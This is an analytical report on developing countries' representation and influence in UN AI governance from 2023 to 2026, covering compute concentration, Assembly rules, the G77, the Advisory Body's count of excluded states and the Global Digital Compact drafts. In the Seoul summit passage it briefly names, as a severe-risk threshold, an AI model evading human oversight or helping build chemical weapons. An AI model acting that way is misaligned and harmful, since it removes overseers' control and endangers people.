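# Developing-country representation in United Nations AI governance, 2023–2026

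## What representation and influence mean in United Nations AI governance

Developing countries hold most of the seats in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, but few of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are subject to their laws. Since 2023 their governments have used the UN to seek a larger role in AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which states try to steer the technology. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue open to all 193 member states. How much influence developing countries gain from a place in these bodies depends on what the bodies can decide and on whether the companies and governments that control AI development have any reason to act on those decisions.

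### Who builds frontier AI and who bears the risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies in a few countries train these models and largely decide what data to use, which safeguards to add and when a model is ready for release. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first assessment, developers also design most of the methods for testing their own models' safety, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

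A company's poor decision can harm people in other countries. The Panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits. Its example is a scam in East Africa conducted in local languages through mobile-money platforms. The victims' government has no authority over a developer on another continent and, in most cases, no staff who could test the model. Larger failures would affect more countries. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

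Host states, chiefly the United States and China, are those whose law governs a frontier developer. Risk-bearing states face harm from frontier AI but have no frontier developer under their jurisdiction. Most risk-bearing states are developing countries, and the Panel judged the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer means of limiting the damage. But some are rich, and many advanced economies also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Even a wealthy risk-bearing state lacks a host state's legal authority over frontier developers. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster in Iraq, reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to shut down its two most advanced models three days after their release, citing national security. A risk-bearing state could at most have blocked the models within its own borders.

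The concentration is easiest to measure in computing power, or compute, meaning the specialised chips on which companies train and run their models. The Panel put the US share of the compute in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters at 75 per cent in 2025, China's at 15 per cent and everyone else's at 10 per cent. The United States and China together have roughly 90 per cent, the figure given in UN News' *AI explained*.

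That figure is uncertain. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled the underlying data for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from public sources up to March 2025. They estimate that their dataset captures only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treat the Chinese numbers in such data as a lower bound, because coverage is thin and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* relies on customs records. By that method, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower total does not show that the two countries' combined share is falling, because the first method counts large known machines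 and the second counts chips wherever they went. Together, the estimates suggest a joint share of between 80 and 90 per cent.

A cluster's location is also an imperfect guide to who controls it because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, customers can rent many of these machines remotely. A country can therefore house a large data centre and remain a risk-bearing state. Ownership is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

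Counts of models show the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, attributes 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95. The Panel cites the same survey but gives different totals, with 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 13 from the rest of the world. Later additions to the database may explain the difference, and the ranking is the same. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier" because it includes models that matter for their citations or historical interest, so these counts probably overstate the number of organisations working at the frontier.

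### What a United Nations decision can oblige a state to do

The United Nations Charter gives every member of the General Assembly one vote, whatever its size or wealth, and no state has a veto there. Important questions, including the budget, elections to the main councils and recommendations on peace and security, need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Other questions need a simple majority.

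The majority's voting power is limited. Under Article 10 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, its decisions bind member states only on the UN's regular budget, certain elections, and the admission, suspension and expulsion of members. Article 22 lets the Assembly establish subsidiary bodies, so a majority can set up a panel or a dialogue on AI, but it cannot require any state to license, inspect or restrain its AI companies. A state reluctant to regulate its AI companies can also cite Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, with an exception for Security Council enforcement. Companies are not members of the UN, so an Assembly resolution affects them only when a host state puts it into law or when they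 choose to follow it.

States adopt a resolution by consensus, meaning without a vote, unless at least one of them requests a vote. According to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for organisers of student simulations, roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions are adopted by consensus. Consensus does not require unanimity, because a government can let a text pass and then explain its reservations. A recorded vote documents each state's position.

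The guide makes a practical case for consensus. Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so states are most likely to carry them out when all have agreed on the wording, and a state that lost a vote is less likely to comply. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, warns of UN talks on AI risk settling on the lowest common denominator. Both points are sound, and they leave developing countries with an awkward choice. If they force a vote, they can pass strong wording over the objection of a host state, which then has little reason to honour it. Consensus keeps the host state committed to the text, but they have to give up any wording it refuses.

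Consensus on frontier AI is likely to require large concessions to the states that host its developers. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numerical values that make a model work. A consensus text will therefore probably contain the least on restraint and inspection, and may contain more on subjects that require little of the host states.

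Assembly resolutions can still have influence without creating legal duties. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), a guide from an American group that advocates for the UN, credits them with political and moral clout because the Assembly has universal membership. A recommendation can give a sympathetic legislator an argument or set a standard by which others judge a company. Evidence of these effects has to come from what governments and companies later did, because a resolution's adoption doesn't show that they occurred.

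The Security Council can go further. Its 15 members may determine that a situation threatens the peace and decide on measures up to interrupting economic relations and communications. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all member states agree to carry out its decisions. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes and the concurrence of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and the United States, the two chief host states, can therefore each veto a binding measure against their own developers. The Council is the only UN body with the power to compel those developers, but it can do so only with the consent of the government that already regulates them.

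### Developing countries as a bloc

Developing countries rarely negotiate alone at the UN. The Group of 77 (G77), which 77 of them founded in 1964, now has 134 members and exists in part to strengthen their joint negotiating capacity. Its chair acts as spokesman and rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay holds the post in New York for 2026. For a small mission with a few diplomats and dozens of drafts to follow, a common spokesman may be the only way to take part in an entire negotiation. A united G77 could also, in principle, carry a General Assembly vote on an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority, or 129 votes if all 193 members vote. To stay united, the group needs a position broad enough for both city-states with large technology sectors and countries where much of the population is offline.

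The bloc issues its statements on AI as the "Group of 77 and China". China deliberately presents itself as close to the group. In *As a Member of the Developing World China Will Always Speak up*, Foreign Minister Wang (2013) described China to the group as a fellow developing country. In Xinhua's *China firmly stands with G77 in safeguarding int'l fairness, justice* (2024), a ministry spokesperson called China the G77's closest cooperation partner. On AI, the partnership joins a host state with more than a hundred risk-bearing states. Their interests overlap on access to technology and on capacity-building, which is help with the skills, institutions, data and computing power a country needs to use and govern AI. They overlap less on limits for developers, because some of those developers are Chinese. A joint G77 and China position is therefore good evidence of what developing countries and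 China can agree to ask for, but weaker evidence of everything that risk-bearing states want.

It is also unclear which countries count as developing. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* records that many Sustainable Development Goal targets refer to developing countries, although there is no agreed method for distinguishing them from developed ones. Individual agencies keep their own lists; UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, still maintained a "developing economies" grouping in March 2025. For the politics of AI governance, the most useful test is membership of the G77, because it shows which governments choose to bargain as developing countries. In this report, "developing country" therefore means a G77 member, with China treated separately as a host state. Totals from agencies that use their own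 lists will differ somewhat.

### From having a seat to changing a decision

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several senses of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and two of them matter here. Descriptive representation means that a body's members share the relevant features of the population they represent, such as region, sex or language. Substantive representation means acting for other people, in their interest and in a way that responds to their wishes.

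The UN's scientific panel is descriptively broad because it includes researchers from Burkina Faso, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, but its members serve in a personal capacity and have no mandate to act for any government. A diplomat who speaks for Uganda in the General Assembly has such a mandate, but whether she represents Ugandans substantively depends on how well her instructions reflect their interests.

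Influence goes beyond representation because it requires changing a decision. A delegate can represent her country faithfully throughout a negotiation and still lose every point. Influence is also harder to observe, because nobody can see what the decision would have been if the state had stayed away. The usable evidence is indirect and consists of what a government asked for, what the early drafts contained, who objected, what survived in the adopted text, and what anyone did afterwards. A match between a request and the final wording is weak evidence of influence if the host states wanted the same thing from the start, and stronger evidence if they resisted and then gave way.

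Representation without influence still has some value. Officials who attend learn what others plan and meet the people who run the relevant institutions. Chatham House, though doubtful about the UN, accepts that UN processes signal willingness to talk and make later cooperation easier. But wide attendance can also lend legitimacy to a process that leaves the important decisions with those who already made them. Five questions help to distinguish representation from influence in any body.

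1. Is the state present? This covers the right to attend and also the money and staff to do so.
2. Can it speak, on the record and before the others have settled the outcome?
3. Can it set the agenda, by adding a subject that more powerful states would prefer to leave off?
4. Can it shape the adopted text? The best sign is wording that it proposed and that survived opposition.
5. Does that text change what developers or host states do? A new law would count, as would a delayed release or a safety test that a company would not otherwise have run.

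These questions were devised for this subject. No UN document prescribes them, and they are not an established scale in political science. The first four draw on Pitkin's distinction and move from being present towards acting effectively for someone. The fifth asks whether any of this reached the decision-makers. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, and the answers can differ between topics within a single meeting.

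The Security Council offers an example from outside AI. Suppose a war sends refugees into a neighbouring state that has no seat on the Council. Under Article 31 of the United Nations Charter, that state may join the discussion "without vote" if the Council considers its interests specially affected. Article 35 also lets it bring the situation to the Council's attention, although the Council decides whether to take the matter up. The state can shape the text of a resolution only by persuading members who have votes. The resolution may still change a great deal on the ground, including for the neighbour, because it can bind every member state. In the General Assembly, the same state has a seat and an equal vote, and it can speak and propose its own resolution, but no government would be legally bound to carry that resolution out.

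## The Advisory Body and the 118 states outside AI governance initiatives, 2023–2024

### The members and their consultations

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, to recommend how states should govern the technology together. He had proposed such a group in his 2020 roadmap on digital cooperation. By the UN's count, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity for 12 months. They were selected through a call for experts in August 2023. The UN's website gives the number of nominations as over 2,000, while the slides for the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, give more than 1,800 from 128 countries. On either figure, about one nominee in 50 got a seat.

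Governments neither elected nor instructed the Advisory Body's members, who came from government, companies, universities and civil society. Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* names two of them, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. The body therefore included an executive of a frontier AI developer but no nationals of about 160 states.

The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023. It contained five principles, the first of which called for inclusive governance of AI, and seven functions that international institutions might perform. The members ranked the functions by institutional "hardness", from horizon-scanning (watching for scientific developments and building agreement about them) as the softest to setting norms and holding states and companies to them as the hardest.

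Over the following months, the Advisory Body collected more than 250 written submissions, held 18 thematic sessions with over 500 experts, and met governments and other groups more than 40 times across all regions. Some respondents wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". But feedback on the hardest functions was that states would first need to agree on treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for monitoring and enforcement.

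The Advisory Body also polled about 350 experts on AI risk, including whom AI might harm over the next 18 months. Of the 188 who gave a usable answer to that question, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities. Respondents chose whether to take part and answered in free text, so the counts reflect their concerns rather than who is most exposed.

The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), appeared on 19 September 2024, three days before heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact. The report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

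### How the Advisory Body counted

The best-known finding in the Advisory Body's report is that 118 UN member states were party to none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. Seven states were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Initiative | What it was | States |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Non-binding principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich economies | 46 |
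| G20 AI Principles (2019) | Principles endorsed by the Group of 20 large economies | 19 |
| Council of Europe drafting group (2022–2024) | Negotiations on a treaty about AI, human rights and democracy | 56 |
| GPAI Ministerial Declaration (2022) | A statement by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum | 28 |
| G7 Ministers' Statement (2023) | A statement by the Group of Seven rich democracies | 7 |
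| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | The text of the first AI safety summit, in the United Kingdom | 28 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | The ministers' text from the second summit, in South Korea | 27 |

For most of the initiatives, the Advisory Body counted a state as a party if the state had endorsed the relevant text. For the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, a state needed a place in the drafting group. Participation by the European Union or the African Union did not by itself make a member state a party. The Advisory Body also excluded initiatives confined to one region.

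The 118 states included 48 of the 54 in Africa, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the Western European and Others group, which also covers North America, Australia and New Zealand, were party to at least one initiative.

The Advisory Body's figure names only the seven states at the top, but readers can identify the rest from membership lists. Digital Policy Alert lists 42 states that adopted the OECD principles in 2019, and by December 2023 the OECD counted 46. Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* lists 28 states and the European Union as GPAI members. The UK government published the summit lists in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Council of Europe total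 is the least certain because it assumes that all 46 members and ten outside states took part.

Combined, these lists match the Advisory Body's figure exactly. After the seven states in the most initiatives, two were party to six initiatives, five to five, seven to four, ten to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. An error in the lists would probably have changed at least one of these totals, so the states named are very likely correct.

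Six African states were party to at least one initiative. Egypt had adhered to the OECD principles, South Africa belonged to the G20 and Senegal to GPAI, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The eight Latin American participants were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The ten participants from the Asia-Pacific group were China, Cyprus, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Belarus was the only Eastern European state outside all the initiatives.

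No G77 member was party to more than four of the seven initiatives. Argentina, Brazil, India and Singapore were each party to four, and China to only two, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The 118 states outside the initiatives included wealthy countries such as Qatar and Kuwait. The Advisory Body's slides also place nine of the "top-60 AI nations" in this group.

### Testing the count

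The count of seven states party to all the sampled texts means little, because one of the texts is a G7 statement and only the seven G7 states could be party to it. Without that statement, the count would be nine, since Australia and Türkiye were party to the other six texts. Neither is a G77 member, so developing countries would still have been absent from the group.

The figure of 118 depends less on which texts are counted. Removing any one of the G7, Bletchley or Seoul texts leaves it unchanged, because every state in those texts was also in another. Removing GPAI would raise it to 119, and removing either the OECD or the G20 principles would raise it to 120. At Seoul, 27 states backed the ministers' statement, but only ten backed the leaders' text, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul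 Summit* (2024). Using the leaders' text instead would still give seven states party to all the initiatives and 118 party to none.

The Council of Europe drafting group affects the count much more. Sixteen states count as participants only because of it, and without them the total outside would be 134. Fourteen of the 16 are European, including Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino. The negotiations qualified as interregional because countries such as Japan and Uruguay took part. The African Union's continental AI strategy did not qualify, because it covers one region. Had it counted, almost every African state would have been party to at least one initiative. There is a reasonable case for the rule, since an African strategy gives African governments no place in talks with the United States or China. But the rule also means that four European microstates count as participants in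 AI governance while Ethiopia and Bangladesh, each with more than 100 million people, do not.

The seven texts also overlap in content. The OECD describes its principles as the basis for the G20's, and GPAI ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD principles in their 2022 declaration. A country party to all three had endorsed much the same ideas three times. The count is therefore more useful for identifying states that were party to none of the texts than for ranking those that were party to several.

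The Advisory Body's largest omission was the UN's own texts, namely the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and the General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions on AI, 78/265 and 78/311. Nearly every state is party to these texts, and including any one of them would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. The Advisory Body disclosed the exclusion in the figure's title and in a footnote. But the United Nations press release described the sample as "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives" and the 118 as "missing entirely", which is true only of initiatives outside the UN.

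One could reply that the excluded texts set few terms for the companies that build frontier AI. The Advisory Body counted 29 documents from the UN and related organisations specifically on AI in particular fields, and none is binding. The summit texts are not binding either, but they address developers. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. At Seoul, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a chemical weapon or evading human oversight. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments there. JD Supra's *AI Watch* notes that the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced the sampled G7 statement, also produced a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

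The reply is fair, but it also applies to much of the Advisory Body's sample. The OECD and G20 principles date from 2019 and concern AI in general. Only the Bletchley, Seoul and G7 texts clearly belong in a count of which states helped set expectations for frontier developers. Together they cover 30 states and leave out 163, so the gap in representation on frontier AI was wider than the Advisory Body's headline figure of 118. Eleven of the 30 are G77 members other than China: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

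### Whether a signature is influence

The Advisory Body considered the absence of 118 states from AI governance initiatives a problem for both equity and effectiveness. It held that people affected by a technology should have a say in how states govern it, and that rules covering only a few countries cannot prevent a race to the bottom on safety or deal with an incident that spreads across several countries. It accepted that early initiatives would be selective while governments experimented.

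The Advisory Body also identified topics that the main initiatives had neglected, including access to computing power, capacity-building, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. It took these gaps as a sign that regions with different priorities had too little say. The inference is plausible, but some topics may have been missing for other reasons. For example, governments often handle military AI in separate talks.

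Being party to an initiative is a poor measure of influence over frontier AI. Italy was party to all seven initiatives and China to two, yet China hosts several frontier developers and Italy hosts none of comparable size. A risk-bearing state's signature usually shows that its government was present and accepted the outcome, but not whether it added a subject to the agenda or changed any of the text.

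Some countries signed too late to influence the text. New Zealand, for example, joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The Council of Europe talks are the only entry in the sample where countries were counted for having a place in the drafting, but membership of the drafting group does not show whose wording was kept.

A government outside all seven initiatives had no direct opportunity to speak, propose wording or object in any of them. The count is therefore good evidence that 118 states lacked representation in these forums, but very little evidence that the other 75 had influence.

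### Adding the Paris and New Delhi declarations

Two later AI summits attracted more countries. The Paris summit's statement of February 2025, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 57 UN member states, the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 lists 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

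To update the count, it is enough to check the two lists against the original 118, using the Advisory Body's own rule that a signature by a regional organisation does not cover its members. Five of the 118 signed in Paris: Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand. In New Delhi 29 of them did:

- In Africa, they were Botswana, Ethiopia, Gambia, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania.
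- In the Asia-Pacific group, they were Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, Fiji, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
- In Latin America and the Caribbean, they were Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago.

Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Morocco signed both, so the two declarations together add 31 states. That leaves about 87 states, or 45 per cent of UN members, party to none of the nine texts, down from 61 per cent.

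| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the original seven | Added by Paris or New Delhi | Party to none of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 9 | 39 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 15 | 29 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 31 | 87 |

On the updated count, the number of states party to every text falls from seven to five. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed in Paris, although both later endorsed the New Delhi text. Italy is now party to nine texts, the United States to eight and China to four.

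The figure of 87 is an estimate, partly because signatory lists change after a summit ends. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days of the New Delhi meeting, and two of those three were among the 118. Other states may since have adhered to the OECD principles or one of the older texts, which would lower the total further. The estimate also leaves out the forums of the second half of 2026, including China's new AI organisation and the Paris Call. Finally, the total depends on whether a regional body's signature counts for its members. If the African Union Commission's signature in Paris did, all 39 remaining African states would drop out, leaving 48.

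A more serious limitation is that the new texts contain weaker commitments. In Paris, governments noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul and gave more space to access, energy and jobs. In New Delhi, they noted several voluntary frameworks and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. They set no risk thresholds and gave frontier developers no specific responsibilities. Neither declaration would therefore lower the count of 163 states outside the texts that directly address frontier developers.

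More states joined as the terms for developers became weaker. This is consistent with the bargaining problem that consensus creates at the UN but does not prove it, because France and India also chose broader themes for their summits, and many developing countries wanted a text about access to AI. The New Delhi agenda may have been an improvement for those countries. But a government mainly worried about the safety of models built abroad could sign in New Delhi and still gain no new commitment from the companies that build them.

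### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations.

1. An international scientific panel of independent experts would report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments and other groups together at the UN twice a year to compare approaches to AI governance.
3. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, and identify gaps.
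4. A capacity development network would connect training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data.
5. A global fund for AI would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that could not otherwise obtain them.
6. A global AI data framework would set common principles for the origin, use and exchange of training data.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other proposals and coordinate the UN's work on AI.

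The policy dialogue most directly addressed the exclusion of the 118 states, because every member state could attend. The scientific panel would also broaden participation if its members came from many regions, but its main purpose was to address risk. Governments without staff who could test frontier models would at least get regular assessments from people outside the AI companies, and the panel could issue extra reports when new risks emerged.

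The standards exchange dealt with risk less directly. Developers and regulators cannot compare safety tests if they mean different things by "safety", and the Advisory Body found that terms such as fairness and transparency had no agreed definitions either. The exchange would bring together standards organisations, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. Governments would have no seats of their own, except where a national standards body is part of the state.

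The capacity network and the fund were meant to give countries skills and resources. Trained officials could make a country's presence at the dialogue more useful, and the fund's testing tools could help its regulators or researchers examine a model. The Advisory Body did not promise that the fund would provide access to the computing power that even rich countries struggle to buy, and described the aim as putting "a floor under the AI divide". In the Global Digital Compact, governments replaced the fund with a request for voluntary financing options. The data framework was mainly about who benefits from AI, though common rules on the origin of training data could also make developers more accountable. The AI office had an administrative role.

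None of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations would have required a developer to test a model, delay a release or admit an inspector. The body considered an international AI agency and recognised that AI might one day require monitoring, verification and enforcement. It chose lighter institutions because larger ones would be difficult to build in practice, but said this judgement could change if the risks became more acute.

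That choice made the proposals easier for host states to accept, but they did not fully address the United Nations' complaint, made in a press release, that AI's effects might fall on most people "without their having any say" in the decisions of a few companies. Under the proposed dialogue, a government could voluntarily tell all other governments about an AI incident that had overwhelmed its agencies, but the company responsible would have had no obligation to respond.

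## The 2024 General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

The Advisory Body could only make proposals. While its members were still drafting them, governments took up AI in the General Assembly. Between March and September 2024, they adopted two resolutions on AI and a broader agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly adopted all three without a vote, so each contains only what both the United States and China were willing to let pass.

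### The American and Chinese resolutions

The United States led the drafting of the first of the 2024 resolutions, 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 21 March. The draft circulated ten days earlier had 55 sponsors, 21 of them G77 members, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By the time of adoption it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records the American representative's statement that her country had engaged with more than 120 others on the text.

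In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the Assembly called on member states to help developing countries with digital infrastructure, technical skills, data, compute, financing, and the capacity to regulate and buy AI systems. Paragraph 6 is more relevant to a state worried about models built abroad. It encourages governments, "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities, to promote the testing of AI systems before deployment, ways for users and outsiders to report incidents, and the exchange of information on risks, including those of "advanced" systems. Paragraph 5 is firmer and calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it concerns how states use AI rather than how companies develop it.

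China followed with *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted as resolution 78/311 on 1 July, with over 140 sponsors. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a Xinhua report in China Daily, mentions four rounds of consultations with member states. The resolution encourages developed countries, and developing countries that can afford it, to offer training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technical assistance. It also affirms that states should have equal opportunities to design and use AI. It contains no provision on testing models before release.

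| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Co-sponsors | 123 | Over 140 |
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | Capacity-building in developing countries |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Testing before deployment | Encouraged | Not covered |
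| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Follow-up | None specified | A report by the Secretary-General, within existing resources |

The United States and China both wanted developing countries to co-sponsor their resolutions, and capacity-building was the obvious thing to offer. ABC News described the two as rivals, each determined to shape AI's future, but cooperating on these early steps. The United States supported the Chinese resolution, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary. At the same press conference, he attacked a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment that the new resolution called for.

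The American resolution had already called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" in a paragraph on public-private collaboration, which shows how closely the two texts are related. China's version addressed the call to the international community, which made it easier to cite against US restrictions, though neither version obliged the United States to change anything.

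Developing countries gained more from the competition between the host states on representation than on material help. Both resolutions endorse their "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in AI governance forums, so by July each of the two main host states had accepted the principle twice. The competition also produced more offers of help, but no obligation to deliver it. Neither resolution sets an amount of money, and transfer "on mutually agreed terms" leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse.

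### The AI paragraphs of the Compact

The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, the declaration that heads of state and government adopted in September 2024. Besides AI, it covers internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data. Its opening paragraphs confine it to the non-military domain, as both resolutions had done for AI. The Pact itself covers autonomous weapons. The limit depends on how a model is used, so the same model can fall under the Compact in a hospital but not in an army.

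Paragraphs 50 to 63 of the Compact cover AI governance. In paragraph 50, governments recognise the need for a risk-based approach "with the full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", and for the participation of companies, researchers and civil society. In paragraphs 51 to 53, they acknowledge work already under way elsewhere, commit to sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks under international law, and promise to govern the technology in the public interest. They single out support for developing countries' AI capacities. Paragraph 54 gives the UN "an important role", though China had advocated a leading one.

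Paragraph 55 of the Global Digital Compact lists four aims, which are to improve scientific understanding, make national approaches compatible, build capacity, and promote transparency and human oversight. In paragraph 56, governments commit to establishing a scientific panel with balanced geographic representation and to starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings. They left the rules for both to later talks. Under paragraph 57, two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, would lead those talks, and the Assembly would adopt the result.

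In paragraph 58, governments call on standards organisations to work together, and in paragraph 59 they promote AI systems that preserve linguistic diversity. In paragraphs 60 to 62, on capacity-building, they encourage partnerships that widen access to open models, training data and compute. They also commit to using existing UN mechanisms and to supporting affordable computing and local data sets through South–South and North–South cooperation.

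Paragraph 63, on financing, encourages more investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists, and invites the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund. The paragraph contains no funding pledges from governments.

### How the text changed between April and September

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. They issued a zero draft in April 2024, a first revision in May, a second on 26 June and a third, *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July. The drafts show which proposals governments could not agree on.

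| Text | Scientific panel | Dialogue | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Reports every six months, with early warning if necessary | Annual; experts from society, industry and government AI safety institutes | Global fund with a target of $100 million |
| First revision | Reports, with no schedule; work on shared methods and mitigation | Annual "contact group" of government experts on AI safety and governance | Global fund, starting with $100 million |
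| Second revision | Annual reports; balanced geographic representation | Annual; all member states | Global fund, no amount |
| Third revision | No reporting schedule | Governments and other stakeholders; no set frequency | "Innovative financing options", no fund |
| Final text | No reporting schedule | Governments and other stakeholders; no set frequency | Voluntary options that take the proposed fund into account |

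The dialogue changed the most. The original plan built it around AI safety institutes, which few states had in April 2024, so it would have favoured the countries already active in the AI summits. The second revision opened the dialogue to all member states. It also replaced the plan to align risk management and safety frameworks and promote safety standards developed through the summits with "shared understandings and emerging best practices". Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* also noted lighter language on the dialogue's role and on the fund. A more general aim, support for interoperable "norms, safety standards as well as risk management", remained in the text until June and was removed in July.

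Wider participation therefore came with a less demanding agenda, as it later did at the Paris and New Delhi summits. The drafts do not record who asked for either change, and one may not have been conceded in exchange for the other. Remarks after the adoption suggest why some advanced economies accepted a less demanding UN agenda. In the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), the United States cautioned against duplication on AI, and the United Kingdom wanted UN mechanisms to complement wider international work.

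### What survived of the Advisory Body's recommendations

The Advisory Body published its final report only three days before governments adopted the Compact, whose wording on the panel and the dialogue had barely changed since July. A match between the two documents shows how much of the Advisory Body's plan governments were ready to endorse in September 2024, but given this timing, it doesn't prove that one produced the other.

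| Recommendation | What the Compact contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A commitment to create it, without the proposed annual, quarterly and special reports | Kept, details postponed |
| Policy dialogue | A commitment to start it, without the proposed two meetings a year or sharing of AI incidents | Kept in outline |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards organisations to collaborate | Dropped as an institution |
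| Capacity development network | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing UN mechanisms | Weakened |
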